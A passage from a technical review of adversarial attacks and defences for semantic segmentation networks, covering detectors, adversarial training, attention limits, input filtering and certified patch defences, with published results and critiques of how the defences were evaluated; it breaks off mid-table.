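They used this network to find lost cargo, animals and other objects that the segmentation network had never learned. In one example, it also marked people whom the segmentation network had missed without any attack. They did not test it on adversarial attacks. For those, they used the simpler edge comparison because whole-map attacks are easy to spot. The comparison by Nakka and Salzmann therefore shows that the edge-based version is weak against local attacks, but it doesn't rule out re-synthesis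 in general. However, an attacker who knows about the defence could target the discrepancy network directly, because it has a gradient.

### Patches and strong activations

A patch has to influence many labels from a small area, which may require unusually strong signals inside the network. Rossolini and colleagues use this to detect patches by looking for activations (the values that the network's layers compute) that are much higher than those of clean images. The high activations originate at the patch, so they can help locate it, but the mislabelled pixels may be elsewhere. Faint noise spread over a large area might not produce such high activations.

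A defence-aware attacker would penalise high activations while optimising the patch and accept a weaker effect. The detector would still be useful if evading it removed most of the attack's effect. An AUROC measured on ordinary patches can't show this, because those patches were optimised without any penalty on high activations.

Nakka and Salzmann tested their detector, which uses the related approach based on feature distances, against universal patches. With a patch covering 2.3% of the image, it scored 1.00 on FCN, PSPNet and PSANet and 0.92 on DANet. With a patch covering 1%, it scored 1.00 on PSPNet and PSANet, 0.88 on FCN and 0.77 on DANet, according to the supplement.

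These tests compare attacked images with images that contain no patch, so the detector might react to any strange object in the middle of the road. Adding harmless posters or patches of random colours to the clean images would show whether it can tell an attack from an object that is merely unusual.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) uses a verification step that marks every part of the output that a patch could have affected.

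### Uncertainty in the output

The detector of Maag and colleagues needs only the class probabilities that the network already produces. Its main measure is the entropy of each pixel:

$$E_j=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{j,k}\,\log p_{j,k}$$

*K* is the number of classes and $p_{j,k}$ is the probability of class *k* at pixel *j*. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if all classes are equally likely. It is about 0.24 if two of the 19 Cityscapes classes each have a probability of one half. Successfully attacked areas often have higher entropy than the same areas in a clean image.

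The simplest version of the detector averages the entropy over the image and applies a threshold. Other versions also use the average probability of each class and two further measures of uncertainty, which gives 22 numbers per image. Some learn only from clean images. The supervised versions also learn from one weak attack, FGSM with a limit of 2 levels, and Maag and colleagues then test them on many other attacks. This is a fairer test of how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks than training and testing on the same kind.

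Across all attacks and five networks, the average detection accuracy was 89.36%. That figure is optimistic because it uses the threshold that turned out best in each test. A real system would have to set its threshold before knowing which attack to expect.

The most relevant results come from attacks that delete cars or pedestrians from the output of DeepLabV3+. The AUROC was between 80% and 100%, depending on the attack and the version of the detector. This is surprisingly high for a method that mostly averages over the image. If the entropy of the 8,192 pedestrian pixels rose from 0 to 0.24, the average for the whole image would rise by less than 0.004. But the noise in these attacks covered the whole image and probably made the network less certain in many other places. An attack that altered only a small area might leave much less to measure. Maag and colleagues describe patch attacks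 but did not test the detector on them in this study.

The attack method may also have made the deletions easier to detect. Two of the deletion attacks used DAG, which drops a pixel from its objective as soon as the pixel has the label the attacker wants. Many false labels may then be only slightly more probable than the next most likely label, which gives high entropy. When Maag and colleagues tried to produce the label map of another street, they found DAG easier to detect than PGD, which made the predictions more certain in large areas of the false map. They didn't use PGD to delete a class.

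The detector did poorly against untargeted iterative FGSM, although this was one of the strongest attacks. The network often assigned a few wrong classes to large areas and did so with low uncertainty, as it would on clean images. Detection was also less accurate on the two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, than on the convolutional networks, perhaps because the attacks changed fewer of their labels.

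Maag and colleagues name spatial consistency as the only earlier detector they know of and don't compare their results with it. Re-synthesis and the feature detector also predate their work, and *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* lists two more detectors, by Klingner and colleagues and by Bär and colleagues. The AUROC of 80% to 100% can't be ranked against the 0.50, 0.82 and 1.00 on PSANet because the networks, the noise and the targets all differ.

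They tried no defence-aware attack and assume that the detector stays private. But an attacker may not need to know its details. Entropy has a gradient, so an attacker can easily add a penalty for uncertain pixels to the loss. Even without that penalty, a targeted attack that continues after the network predicts the false label pushes that label's probability towards 1 and the entropy towards 0.

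## Tests of models trained or redesigned to resist

A detector can flag an attack but doesn't correct the labels. Other defences try to keep the labels correct by training the network on attacked images, changing its architecture or cleaning its input. Researchers mostly judge these defences by accuracy or mIoU over the whole output, and a network can score well on both while missing small pedestrians.

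### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it is learning. For each batch of images, they run a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then update the weights so that the network gives the correct labels for the altered images. The next batch needs new noise, because the weights have changed. The aim is to find

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

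Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label map. The inner maximum is the attacker's task and the outer minimum is the developer's. The developer can only approximate the maximum, usually with three to seven steps, because each step requires another pass through the network.

White-box attacks on a network trained or redesigned to resist them automatically account for the defence, because it is in the weights the attacker uses to compute gradients. A test can still overstate the network's robustness if its attacks are too weak.

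Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, suspected that earlier tests were too weak. Image classifiers usually become less accurate on clean images when they gain robustness, yet several segmentation networks seemed to have become robust with almost no such loss. Two of the best-known training methods, DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT, used batches of half clean and half attacked images.

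The new test used ten attacks with a noise limit of 8 levels. Two were PGD variants with adaptive step sizes, four came from an existing set of attacks with different losses, and four searched for the smallest effective noise, which the researchers then clipped to the limit. They ran all ten on every image and kept the most damaging result, as a white-box attacker could.

The table shows PSPNet's results on Cityscapes, in percent, before and after the attacks. It gives mIoU both pooled over all images and averaged per image.

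| Training | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Per-image mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 93.1 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 | 52.6 → 0.0 |
| DDC-AT, half attacked | 92.8 → 0.0 | 63.9 → 0.0 | 51.0 → 0.0 |
| SegPGD-AT, half attacked | 91.8 → 0.0 | 59.7 → 0.0 | 47.3 → 0.0 |
| PGD, all attacked | 83.8 → 51.5 | 32.7 → 16.4 | 33.1 → 17.6 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 83.3 → 69.8 | 31.2 → 20.3 | 32.4 → 22.7 |

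The networks trained on half-clean batches had no measurable robustness. The same was true of DeepLabV3 and of both networks on PASCAL VOC, where the highest remaining pixel accuracy was 0.51%.

Results for that last network also show that testing with a single attack can be misleading. Its pixel accuracy was 72.6% under the weakest of the ten attacks and 2.75% under the strongest. Taking the worst result for each image lowered the accuracy to 0.51%, because different images were vulnerable to different attacks.

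Training only on attacked images made the network somewhat more robust but much worse on clean images. In the last row of the table, pixel accuracy falls by about 10 points and the pooled mIoU falls by more than half. The network still labels large surfaces such as road correctly but makes many more mistakes on the smaller classes.

On PASCAL VOC, 74% of pixels are background, so a network that labelled everything as background would be 74% accurate. The PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD images reached 79.1% on clean images. On the objects alone it reached 38.5%, compared with 87.6% for the ordinary network, and the attacks reduced its accuracy on objects to 9.1%. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that such networks essentially learn to predict and protect the background.

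### Large objects survive and small ones disappear

The best networks in the evaluation, called SEA-AT, combined a newer convolutional design with a backbone that already had adversarial training. Their developers trained them only on images attacked with five steps of PGD. The networks lost little accuracy on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, the smaller version had a pooled mIoU of 72.1%, compared with 72.5% for the same design with ordinary training.

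Under the ten attacks, the best network's pooled mIoU fell to 32.8%, far better than the 5.9% of the PSPNet trained on SegPGD images. But its per-image mIoU, which gives every image the same weight, fell from 74.1% to 13.2%, so by this measure it was no more robust than the PSPNet, which scored 13.3%.

The two measures can differ this much when objects vary in size. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 100,000 pixels and another a bird of 2,000 pixels, and the attack leaves the first untouched and erases the second. The pooled IoU for "bird" is 100,000 divided by 102,000, or 98%, while the average of the two per-image scores is 50%.

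Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the SEA-AT networks protect large objects and sacrifice small ones. The predicted label maps in their example supported this, since the attacks deleted the small birds completely but left much of the large bird, especially in a SEA-AT network. However, they did not measure how many objects of each size survived, so the strength of the bias is unknown. The evidence also comes from PASCAL VOC. On Cityscapes, the networks trained only on attacked images had slightly higher per-image scores than pooled scores, although both were low.

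A size bias would have two benefits for an attacker who wants to erase a pedestrian. First, the pedestrian would be easier to attack. The pedestrian in the earlier example covers 1.6% of the image and so contributes 1.6% of the terms in the training loss. Training can therefore greatly reduce the loss by making the network robust on the road and buildings but not on the pedestrian. Second, the attacker wants the road and buildings to keep their labels, and robustness in those regions would help preserve them, as the preservation term is meant to do.

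Attacks designed to change every label made small objects disappear, even though they had to spread a limited amount of noise over many targets. We can infer that an attacker who concentrates on one pedestrian would probably do at least as much damage there, but Halmosi and colleagues did not test how well the other labels would be preserved. To find out, one could attack single objects of different sizes with a preservation term and report the regional success rate for each size.

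### RP-PGD and EroSeg

Two newer methods keep the idea of adversarial training but use stronger attacks to produce the training images. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, call their attack region-based, but the regions are not areas the attacker chose. They are three groups of pixels:

- *T*, the pixels that have had correct labels since the attack began
- *B*, the pixels that started with correct labels but have been wrong at least once during the attack
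- *F*, the pixels that the network already mislabelled in the clean image

At step *i* of *N*, the attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{WH}\Big[\frac{2N-i}{2N}\sum_{j\in T}J_j+\frac{i-1}{2N}\sum_{j\in B}J_j+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j\in F}J_j\Big]$$

where $J_j$ is the cross-entropy at pixel *j*. In a three-step attack, the weights for *T*, *B* and *F* start at 5/6, 0 and 1/6 and end at 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The attack first concentrates on pixels it has not yet fooled, then spends more effort on keeping the fooled ones wrong. Pixels in *F* need little attention. In a test with 100 steps of ordinary PGD, fewer than 1% of them returned to the correct label.

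A second part of the loss averages the network's features over the correctly labelled pixels in each class and pushes these averages towards one another, so that the classes become harder to tell apart.

The following results are mIoU percentages for PSPNet on Cityscapes. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the number after PGD is the number of steps.

| Training attack | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 | PGD, 100 |
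|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 13.0 |
| RP-PGD, 3 steps | 71.6 | 38.6 | 35.2 | 18.6 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.2 | 29.6 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| RP-PGD, 7 steps | 70.1 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 26.0 |

Training with RP-PGD instead of SegPGD raised the score under the longest attack by 5.5 points with three training steps and by 2.9 points with seven. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered clean mIoU by 2.4 points with three steps and by 3.9 with seven. Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepFool and an attack with an ℓ2 limit, and found gains in most comparisons.

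The remaining scores are doubtful evidence of real robustness. The researchers trained in the same setting as DDC-AT, which mixes clean and attacked images in equal parts. In their tests, DDC-AT kept an mIoU of 5.3% after 100 steps of PGD, and three-step SegPGD training kept 13.0%. Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks reduced the mIoU of networks trained by the same two methods to 0.01%. The studies processed images differently, but the stronger attacks are the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

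Transfer tests also show that the scores in the table are too optimistic as estimates of the worst case. Zhang and colleagues computed noise on an adversarially trained PSPNet with 100 steps of RP-PGD and applied it to a DeepLabV3 trained with three-step RP-PGD. The DeepLabV3's mIoU fell to 16.7% on Cityscapes and 15.1% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 22.7% and 22.8% under a white-box attack with 100 steps of PGD. A white-box attacker can always reuse noise from another network, so the strongest white-box attack must lower mIoU at least as much as the transferred noise did. The 100 steps of PGD evidently didn't find the most damaging noise.

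*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* proposes a training attack called EroSeg, which starts with the pixels that are easiest to change. At first it considers only correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below a threshold of 0.8. The threshold then rises at each step *t*:

$$\tau_t=1-0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

It reaches 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so the attack gradually takes in more stable pixels. Mislabelling the uncertain pixels is meant to weaken the context that would otherwise correct their neighbours. The loss also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. That might reduce the bias towards large backgrounds, but it doesn't give a small object more weight per pixel than a large one.

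EroSeg's gains over RP-PGD were modest. Under 20 steps of PGD, its mIoU was 0.5 to 1.8 points higher, depending on the network, the dataset and the number of training steps. For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes with seven training steps, the mIoU was 25.4% with EroSeg and 24.6% with RP-PGD. Without an attack, EroSeg scored 50.9%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training.

The trained networks were tested only against CW and PGD with 10 or 20 steps, a weaker test than the one for RP-PGD. Neither study uses the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues, and neither reports per-image mIoU or results by object size in its main comparisons. Their gains are averages over classes, so a developer can't tell from them whether the training helped protect pedestrians.

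### How a patch captures attention

Adversarial training tries to make the whole network less sensitive. Another defense against patches weakens the connections through which a patch's effect spreads. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this for networks that use attention in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*.

In an attention layer, each position computes a score for every position in the image. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

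$$M_{ik}=\frac{e^{A_{ik}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{A_{ij}}}$$

$A_{ik}$ is the score that position *i* gives to position *k*, *N* is the number of positions, and $M_{ik}$ is the resulting share. The new features at position *i* are an average of the features at all positions, weighted by these shares.

Because softmax is exponential, one high score can take nearly all the attention. If one of 1,024 positions has a score of 10 and the rest have zero, that position receives 96% of the attention. If an attacker can design a patch that gets such scores from positions all over the image, the patch's features largely replace those of the road, cars and pedestrians.

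Yuan and colleagues give evidence that attention spreads the damage. They put a patch of 150 by 150 pixels in the lower right corner of images from ADE20K and tried to replace every class in the output with one absent from the scene. They measured the mIoU between the output and the attacker's false map, so a high value means a successful attack. The mIoU was 7% for an FCN and 40% for a convolutional network with an added attention layer. PoolFormer, which has the general structure of a transformer but uses simple pooling instead of attention, scored 10%. A transformer with attention across the whole image scored 79%. These networks differ in other ways, but the pattern is hard to explain by transformer structure alone.

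### Limiting the attention any one place receives

The defence has two parts. The first squeezes the scores into a fixed range before the softmax:

$$A'_{ik}=\frac12\Big(\frac{A_{ik}}{1+|A_{ik}|}+1\Big)\,\log\Big((N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}\Big)$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the new score lies between 0 and the logarithm on the right. Even if one position has the highest possible score and all others have the lowest, its share can't exceed *T*, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.3. The second part randomly discards half of the shares, both in training and in use, so a position sometimes receives nothing from the patch.

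Nearly all the benefit comes from the limit. On SegFormer, the limit lowered the match with the attacker's map from 49.3% to 34.1%, and adding the random discarding lowered it only slightly further, to 33.7%. The comparison also strengthens the case that long-range connections cause the vulnerability, because it keeps the network's general design and changes only how the network uses attention.

The table shows the effect of the complete defence, in percent. The last column gives the share of pixels outside the patch that still had the correct label under attack. Without an attack, this share was 80% to 83%.

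| Network | Clean mIoU | Match with the attacker's map | Correct pixels under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal (convolutional, with attention) | 42.1 → 42.0 | 40.4 → 14.6 | 9.1 → 25.6 |
| SegFormer | 48.3 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 33.7 | 7.6 → 13.9 |
| SeMask (attention within windows) | 49.4 → 48.6 | 30.6 → 18.3 | 34.5 → 45.1 |
| UPerNet with Swin (attention within windows) | 47.6 → 46.8 | 22.8 → 14.3 | 41.6 → 49.5 |

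The defence lowers clean mIoU by less than one point and makes it much harder for attackers to make the network output a segmentation map of their choice. It is far less effective at keeping the labels correct. SegFormer still mislabels 86% of the pixels outside the patch.

In an untargeted test on Cityscapes with a smaller patch, the defence raised SegFormer's mIoU under attack from 23.6% to 32.7%. DDC-AT reached 32.9%, but it took about three times as long to train and had a lower clean score, 76.9% compared with 78.0%. Combining the two gave 33.5%.

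The limit is weak because it applies to single positions, while a patch usually covers many. If each position represents 16 by 16 pixels, a patch of 150 by 150 pixels covers about 81 of 1,024 positions. Suppose all 81 get the highest possible score and every other position gets a score in the middle of the range. Each patch position then receives less than 1% of the attention, well below the limit, but together they receive 64%. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that most of the attention stays on the clean image. Yuan and colleagues' results for larger patches are consistent with this. With the defence, the match with the attacker's map on SegFormer rose from 13.7% for a patch 100 pixels wide to 42.7% for one 175 pixels wide.

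### The attacks on refined attention

Yuan and colleagues tested ten attacks, including two that they designed against the defence. One is meant to make the attention more uneven, and the other to increase the attention on the patch. Both add a term to DAG, the attack used in the table.

On two of the three defended networks in this test, neither defence-aware attack did better than plain DAG. On SegFormer, for example, the match with the attacker's map was 30.8% and 31.2% for the defence-aware attacks, 33.7% for plain DAG and 39.1% for AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. On SeMask, the third network, the attack that makes the attention more uneven beat plain DAG by 0.3 points, and by 2.5 points when the target was a pattern of stripes. AutoAttack was stronger than both defence-aware attacks on all three networks. An attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore that knowledge,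 so a well-tuned defence-aware attack should be at least as strong as the plain one. Where these two were weaker, the added terms probably misdirected the optimisation. The tests show that the defence withstands ten particular attacks to some extent, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts well.

The formula may also hinder the attacker's search. When a raw score is 10, the squeezing function is 121 times flatter than at zero, so the gradient the attacker uses to change the score is very small. An attack can stall there even if a harmful patch exists.

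Yuan and colleagues changed Mirsky's IPatch attack by keeping the pixel values within the normal range and targeting the entire label map instead of a small remote region. They also fixed the patch in the lower right corner and made a new one for each image. Under these conditions, the defence lowered the match on SegFormer from 53.2% to 36.1%. This result gives little indication of how the defence would perform against a patch that has to change one distant area, which is an easier goal in some respects because the attacker can ignore most positions.

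None of the ten attacks targeted a chosen region or used a preservation term. In principle, limiting attention should help every part of the image, since the limit applies at every position that draws on context. There is no obvious reason it would favour large objects, as adversarial training seems to. But the scores are averages over all classes or pixels, so a pedestrian could disappear from the predicted segmentation without changing them much.

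*Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks for Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* (2023) also changes the features the network relies on, proposing a framework that extracts robust local features to resist both targeted and untargeted patches in aerial images. Local features are a sensible choice against a patch far from its target, because the pixels around the target are unaltered. They offer less protection when the patch lies on the target, and a network that relies more heavily on them may benefit less from context.

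### Cleaning the input

The defences that require the least work process the image before segmentation, without changing the network. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested three of these defences on a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules.

The attacker sees only the outline the network predicts and may send 500 queries per image sequence. One attack adds noise that resembles the natural speckle of ultrasound, concentrated near the edge of the predicted nodule. The other disturbs the image's middle frequencies, which carry much of the tissue texture. Both attacks try random settings and keep those that do the most harm.

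The defences were a fixed blur and median filter, an average over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies, and a weighted vote over five copies with more varied changes. The scores are Dice coefficients, which divide twice the overlap of the predicted and true nodule by the sum of their areas:

| Defence | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
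| Blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Average over random copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote over random copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The best defence recovered about a third of the loss from the speckle attack, but no defence produced a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack. With only 31 test nodules, the study could have missed a small benefit.

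The Dice coefficient measures only the nodule, so this study comes closer to measuring a chosen region than studies that report an average over many classes. The speckle attack lowered the Dice coefficient by 0.29 but pixel accuracy by only 0.03, from 0.95 to 0.92. Pixel accuracy stayed at 0.92 with all three defences, so it would have shown little of the attack's effect and none of the partial recovery. But the attacks had no preservation term, and with only two classes there was no other object whose label they could have preserved.

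The Dice coefficient on clean images changed by at most 0.003, which Dietrich and McShannon call negligible. Other measures are less favourable. With the blur and median filter, the network found more of the true nodule (81% instead of 76%), but a smaller share of what it marked was correct (76% instead of 81%). The 95th-percentile distance between the predicted and true outlines grew from 33 to 41 pixels. That could matter to a doctor who uses the outline to measure a nodule.

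The filter seems to make the network mark larger areas even without an attack. Part of the recovery under attack may come from these larger areas rather than from removing the noise. The share of the nodule that the network found rose from 52% to 66%, but the distance between the outlines did not improve.

Dietrich and McShannon created the attacked images once, against the undefended network, and then applied each defence. They argue that a hospital could add a defence without the attacker's knowledge. But their attacker can query the system, and the search needs no gradients. If the deployed product included the filter, the same 500 queries would return outlines computed from the filtered images, and the attacker would automatically search for noise that still works after filtering. The random defences would make the outlines less consistent, so the attacker might need more queries.

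## Defences that come with a proof

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed this for two defences that remove patches from an image before a classifier processes it. One smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. With a patch covering about 2% of the image, it kept the classifier's accuracy at 78% under an ordinary attack, but accuracy fell to 14% when the attack took the defence into account. With the other defence, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%.

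A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The worst possible damage within those limits lies between what the best known attack achieves and the most that the certificate allows. If an attack changes the labels of 30% of a pedestrian's pixels and certificates guarantee the labels of another 40%, the worst possible attack changes between 30% and 60%.

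### What a certificate for one pixel means

For a patch attack, the permitted attacks are all patches up to a certain size, with any content and at any position. Let $A(x,p,l)$ be the image *x* with patch *p* at position *l*, and let $h(x)_j$ be the label that the defended system gives to pixel *j*. The pixel has a certificate if

$$h\big(A(x,p,l)\big)_j=h(x)_j\quad\text{for every permitted } p \text{ and } l$$

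Such certificates are well suited to defending against region-specific attacks because they hold whatever the attacker's objective. Certified pixels keep their labels even if the attacker adds a preservation term, chooses a plausible false label or concentrates on a single pedestrian. If certificates cover 60% of a pedestrian's pixels, the untargeted regional success rate can't exceed 40%.

A pixel without a certificate may still be robust, because the method may have failed to find a proof. Even if every uncertified pixel were vulnerable to some patch, one patch might not change them all. A certificate can also apply to a wrong label. If the network labels a pedestrian as road in the clean image, a certificate guarantees that the mistake will persist, so studies usually count only pixels whose labels are both certified and correct.

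Calculating exactly everything a network could output takes too many computing resources for large segmentation models. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, tried two established tools on three segmentation networks, and both ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB. The methods below avoid this calculation by running the network many times on altered copies of the image.

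### Hiding most of the image and taking a vote

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, by Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), introduces demasked smoothing. To keep the labels right despite a patch, which the field calls certified recovery, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the largest permitted patch.
2. Make five copies. The first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each copy hides everything else.
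3. Fill the hidden parts of each copy with an inpainting model, a network that reconstructs missing areas from what remains visible.
4. Run the segmentation network on each completed copy.
5. Give every pixel the label that most copies gave it, and certify the pixel if all five agree.

A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one copy, so at most two copies can contain any part of the patch. The other three are identical to those made from the clean image, so their labels are identical too.

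Certification requires all five copies to agree on a pixel's label in the clean image, because a patch may fully control two of them. If all five label the pixel "person", the patch can change two votes to "road", but "person" still wins by three votes to two. If only four had voted "person" and one "road", the patch could change two of the "person" votes, and "road" would win by three votes to two.

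In general, if a patch can affect at most *T* of *K* copies, at least *K* − *T* votes for the original label remain. They form a majority whenever

$$K\ge 2T+1$$

The proof holds regardless of the quality of the inpainting or the segmentation network. Poor reconstructions lead to more disagreement and fewer certificates, but can't make a certificate false. In a test on 200 images from ADE20K, replacing the inpainting with solid black reduced the share of pixels whose labels were both certified and correct from 47% to 19%.

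Yatsura and colleagues also tried rows and two block patterns. Columns worked best, with 46% of pixels certified and correct on ADE20K, compared with 32% for rows. They suggest that a vertical strip crosses most of the large background areas in a scene, such as sky, buildings and ground, and so gives the inpainting model more information.

### Making sure that a change leaves a trace

Certified detection offers a weaker guarantee. A patch may change a pixel's label, but the change must then trigger an alert at that pixel. The method compares the network's ordinary output with its output for several copies of the image, each with only one vertical strip hidden and filled by inpainting. The strips overlap so that at least one completely covers any permitted patch. For example, if the patch is 2 pixels wide, strips 4 pixels wide can cover columns 1–4, 4–7, 7–10 and so on.

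The system raises an alert at a pixel unless the ordinary output and the outputs for all the copies give it the same label. Suppose that label is "person" in the clean image. The attacker adds a patch that changes the ordinary output to "road", and perhaps the outputs for most of the copies too. But in one copy a strip covers the whole patch, so that copy is the same as before the attack and its output is still "person". The outputs now disagree, so the system raises an alert.

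The guarantee holds only for pixels that get the same label in every copy of the clean image. Pixels on an object narrower than the patch are unlikely to meet this condition, because some strip covers the whole object and the inpainting model will probably replace it with background. These pixels then trigger an alert even without an attack.

A remote patch is still hard to hide from detection in this case. If a strip covers the patch but not the pedestrian, and the network recognises the pedestrian in that copy, the result will disagree with the attacked output, which labels the pedestrian as road. To go undetected, the patch would have to be close enough to the pedestrian for one strip to cover both. Yatsura and colleagues' figures cover all patch positions together, so they may understate the protection against patches far from their target.

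### How much of the output the proofs cover

The table gives results for column masks, in percent. BEiT-B is a transformer. COCO-Stuff, like ADE20K, is a collection of everyday scenes. The last two columns show the share of each class's true pixels with a certified correct label, averaged over classes. Large classes, such as road, building and sky, cover on average more than 20% of the area of the images in which they appear.

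| Network and data | Guarantee and patch size | mIoU without → with defence | Pixels certified and correct | Large classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B, ADE20K | Detection, 1% | 53.1 → 53.1 | 63.6 | 57.3 | 32.6 |
| BEiT-B, ADE20K | Recovery, 0.5% | 53.1 → 24.9 | 46.2 | 41.3 | 13.0 |
| PSPNet, ADE20K | Detection, 1% | 44.4 → 44.4 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 26.4 |
| PSPNet, ADE20K | Recovery, 0.5% | 44.4 → 19.2 | 44.9 | 34.1 | 10.8 |
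| PSPNet, COCO-Stuff | Detection, 1% | 37.8 → 37.8 | 47.1 | 56.9 | 26.8 |
| PSPNet, COCO-Stuff | Recovery, 0.5% | 37.8 → 21.9 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 11.1 |

On ADE20K, certified recovery reduces mIoU on clean images by more than half, because the network segments reconstructions in which about four fifths of the picture is invented. Certified detection leaves the output unchanged, but on clean images about 20% of all pixels trigger an alert even though their labels are correct. That is about 24% of the pixels BEiT-B labels correctly on ADE20K. Since almost every frame would contain alerts, a car would have to treat the affected areas as unknown rather than treat each alert as a sign of an attack.

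Certificates cover much less of the small classes. With certified recovery, BEiT-B has certificates for 41% of the average large class but only 13% of the average class overall. Coverage of individual small objects could be even lower, because a class that is small on average can contain some large objects.

For example, the pedestrian from earlier is 64 pixels wide in an image of 512 by 1024 pixels. A square patch covering 0.5% of that image is about 51 pixels wide. The pedestrian touches two or three columns of that width, so at least two of the five copies contain no part of the pedestrian. Unless the inpainting model fills in a person in the right place by chance, the copies disagree and the pedestrian gets no certificate. If the pedestrian touches only two columns, "person" may lose the vote even when there is no attack.

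A defence can certify a sizeable share of pixels even when its segmentation is useless. Yatsura and colleagues adapted an older defence for image classifiers that shows the network one narrow column of the image and blacks out the rest. Its mIoU was 0.42%, but 28% of the pixels still had certified and correct labels. They explain that the network usually labelled the black areas as wall, which is often correct indoors.

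Yatsura and colleagues also point out that a patch may completely cover a small object, a problem no defence can solve. That limit doesn't apply to a remote patch, which leaves its target visible. A separate count for patches that don't touch the object would be more informative about indirect attacks.

### Patches outside the assumed limits

A certificate for a patch covering 0.5% of the image does not hold for a larger one, and halving the camera's distance from a physical patch roughly quadruples its area in the image, from 0.5% to 2%. The single patches that Rossolini and colleagues tested on Cityscapes covered 2.1% to 8.6% of the image. On 200 ADE20K images, detection results remained high for patches of up to 5%, but recovery results declined slowly as the patch grew to 2%. Shape matters less than size because, as Chiang and colleagues note, a guarantee against a square patch also covers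 any shape that fits inside the square.

The number of patches also matters. With column masks, two patches can affect four copies, so the vote needs at least nine copies, each showing only a ninth of the image.

The same calculation applies when the system must certify an image that may already contain a patch. For recovery, a certificate computed from the attacked image also holds for the clean image, because replacing the patch with the original pixels is itself a permitted change. Yatsura and colleagues therefore certified clean images against two patches to estimate how many certificates would survive an attack. With each patch covering only 0.1% of the image, 42% of BEiT-B's pixel labels on ADE20K were both certified and correct.

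In detection, the guarantee covers a pixel without an alert only if that pixel would also have had no alert in the clean image, which the system doesn't have. The detection figures therefore describe how often an attack on a known clean image would be detected, and a car can't use them to certify the frame it is processing.

Both methods are also far too slow for a car's video stream. On five data-centre graphics cards, certifying the 2,000 validation images of ADE20K took 1.2 hours for recovery (2.2 seconds per image) and 2 hours for detection (3.6 seconds per image).

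### Certificates against faint noise

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) defends against adversarial noise that covers the whole image, where hiding part of the image doesn't help. The method adds much stronger random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote among the network's predictions for them. The random noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

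A small adversarial change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the shifted cloud still largely overlaps with the original one. If a pixel gets the same label in a large enough share of the copies, the shift can't take away that label's majority. When the share exceeds a threshold τ, the label remains the most common one for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is at most

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

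$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, for example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is 0.674 and *R* is about 0.17.

Nobody can compute the exact share, so the method estimates it:

1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies and note each pixel's most common label.
2. Run it on 100 new copies and count how often that label appears. Using new copies prevents lucky guesses from biasing the count.
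3. For each pixel, test whether the count is high enough to conclude that the true share exceeds τ.
4. Give the label to the pixels that pass and abstain on the others.

An image of 1024 by 2048 pixels requires about 2.1 million tests, one for each pixel. If each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly issuing a certificate, there could be about 2,100 false certificates. Fischer, Baader and Vechev therefore correct for the number of tests, so that the chance of any false certificate in the image is at most 0.1%. Under the simplest correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the pixels, a label must appear in at least 98 of the 100 copies to pass the test for τ = 0.75.

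Abstaining is essential to the method. If the system had to certify the complete label map, a single unstable pixel could make the whole certificate fail. The table shows results for 100 Cityscapes images:

| Model | Certified radius *R* | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Pixels without a label | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
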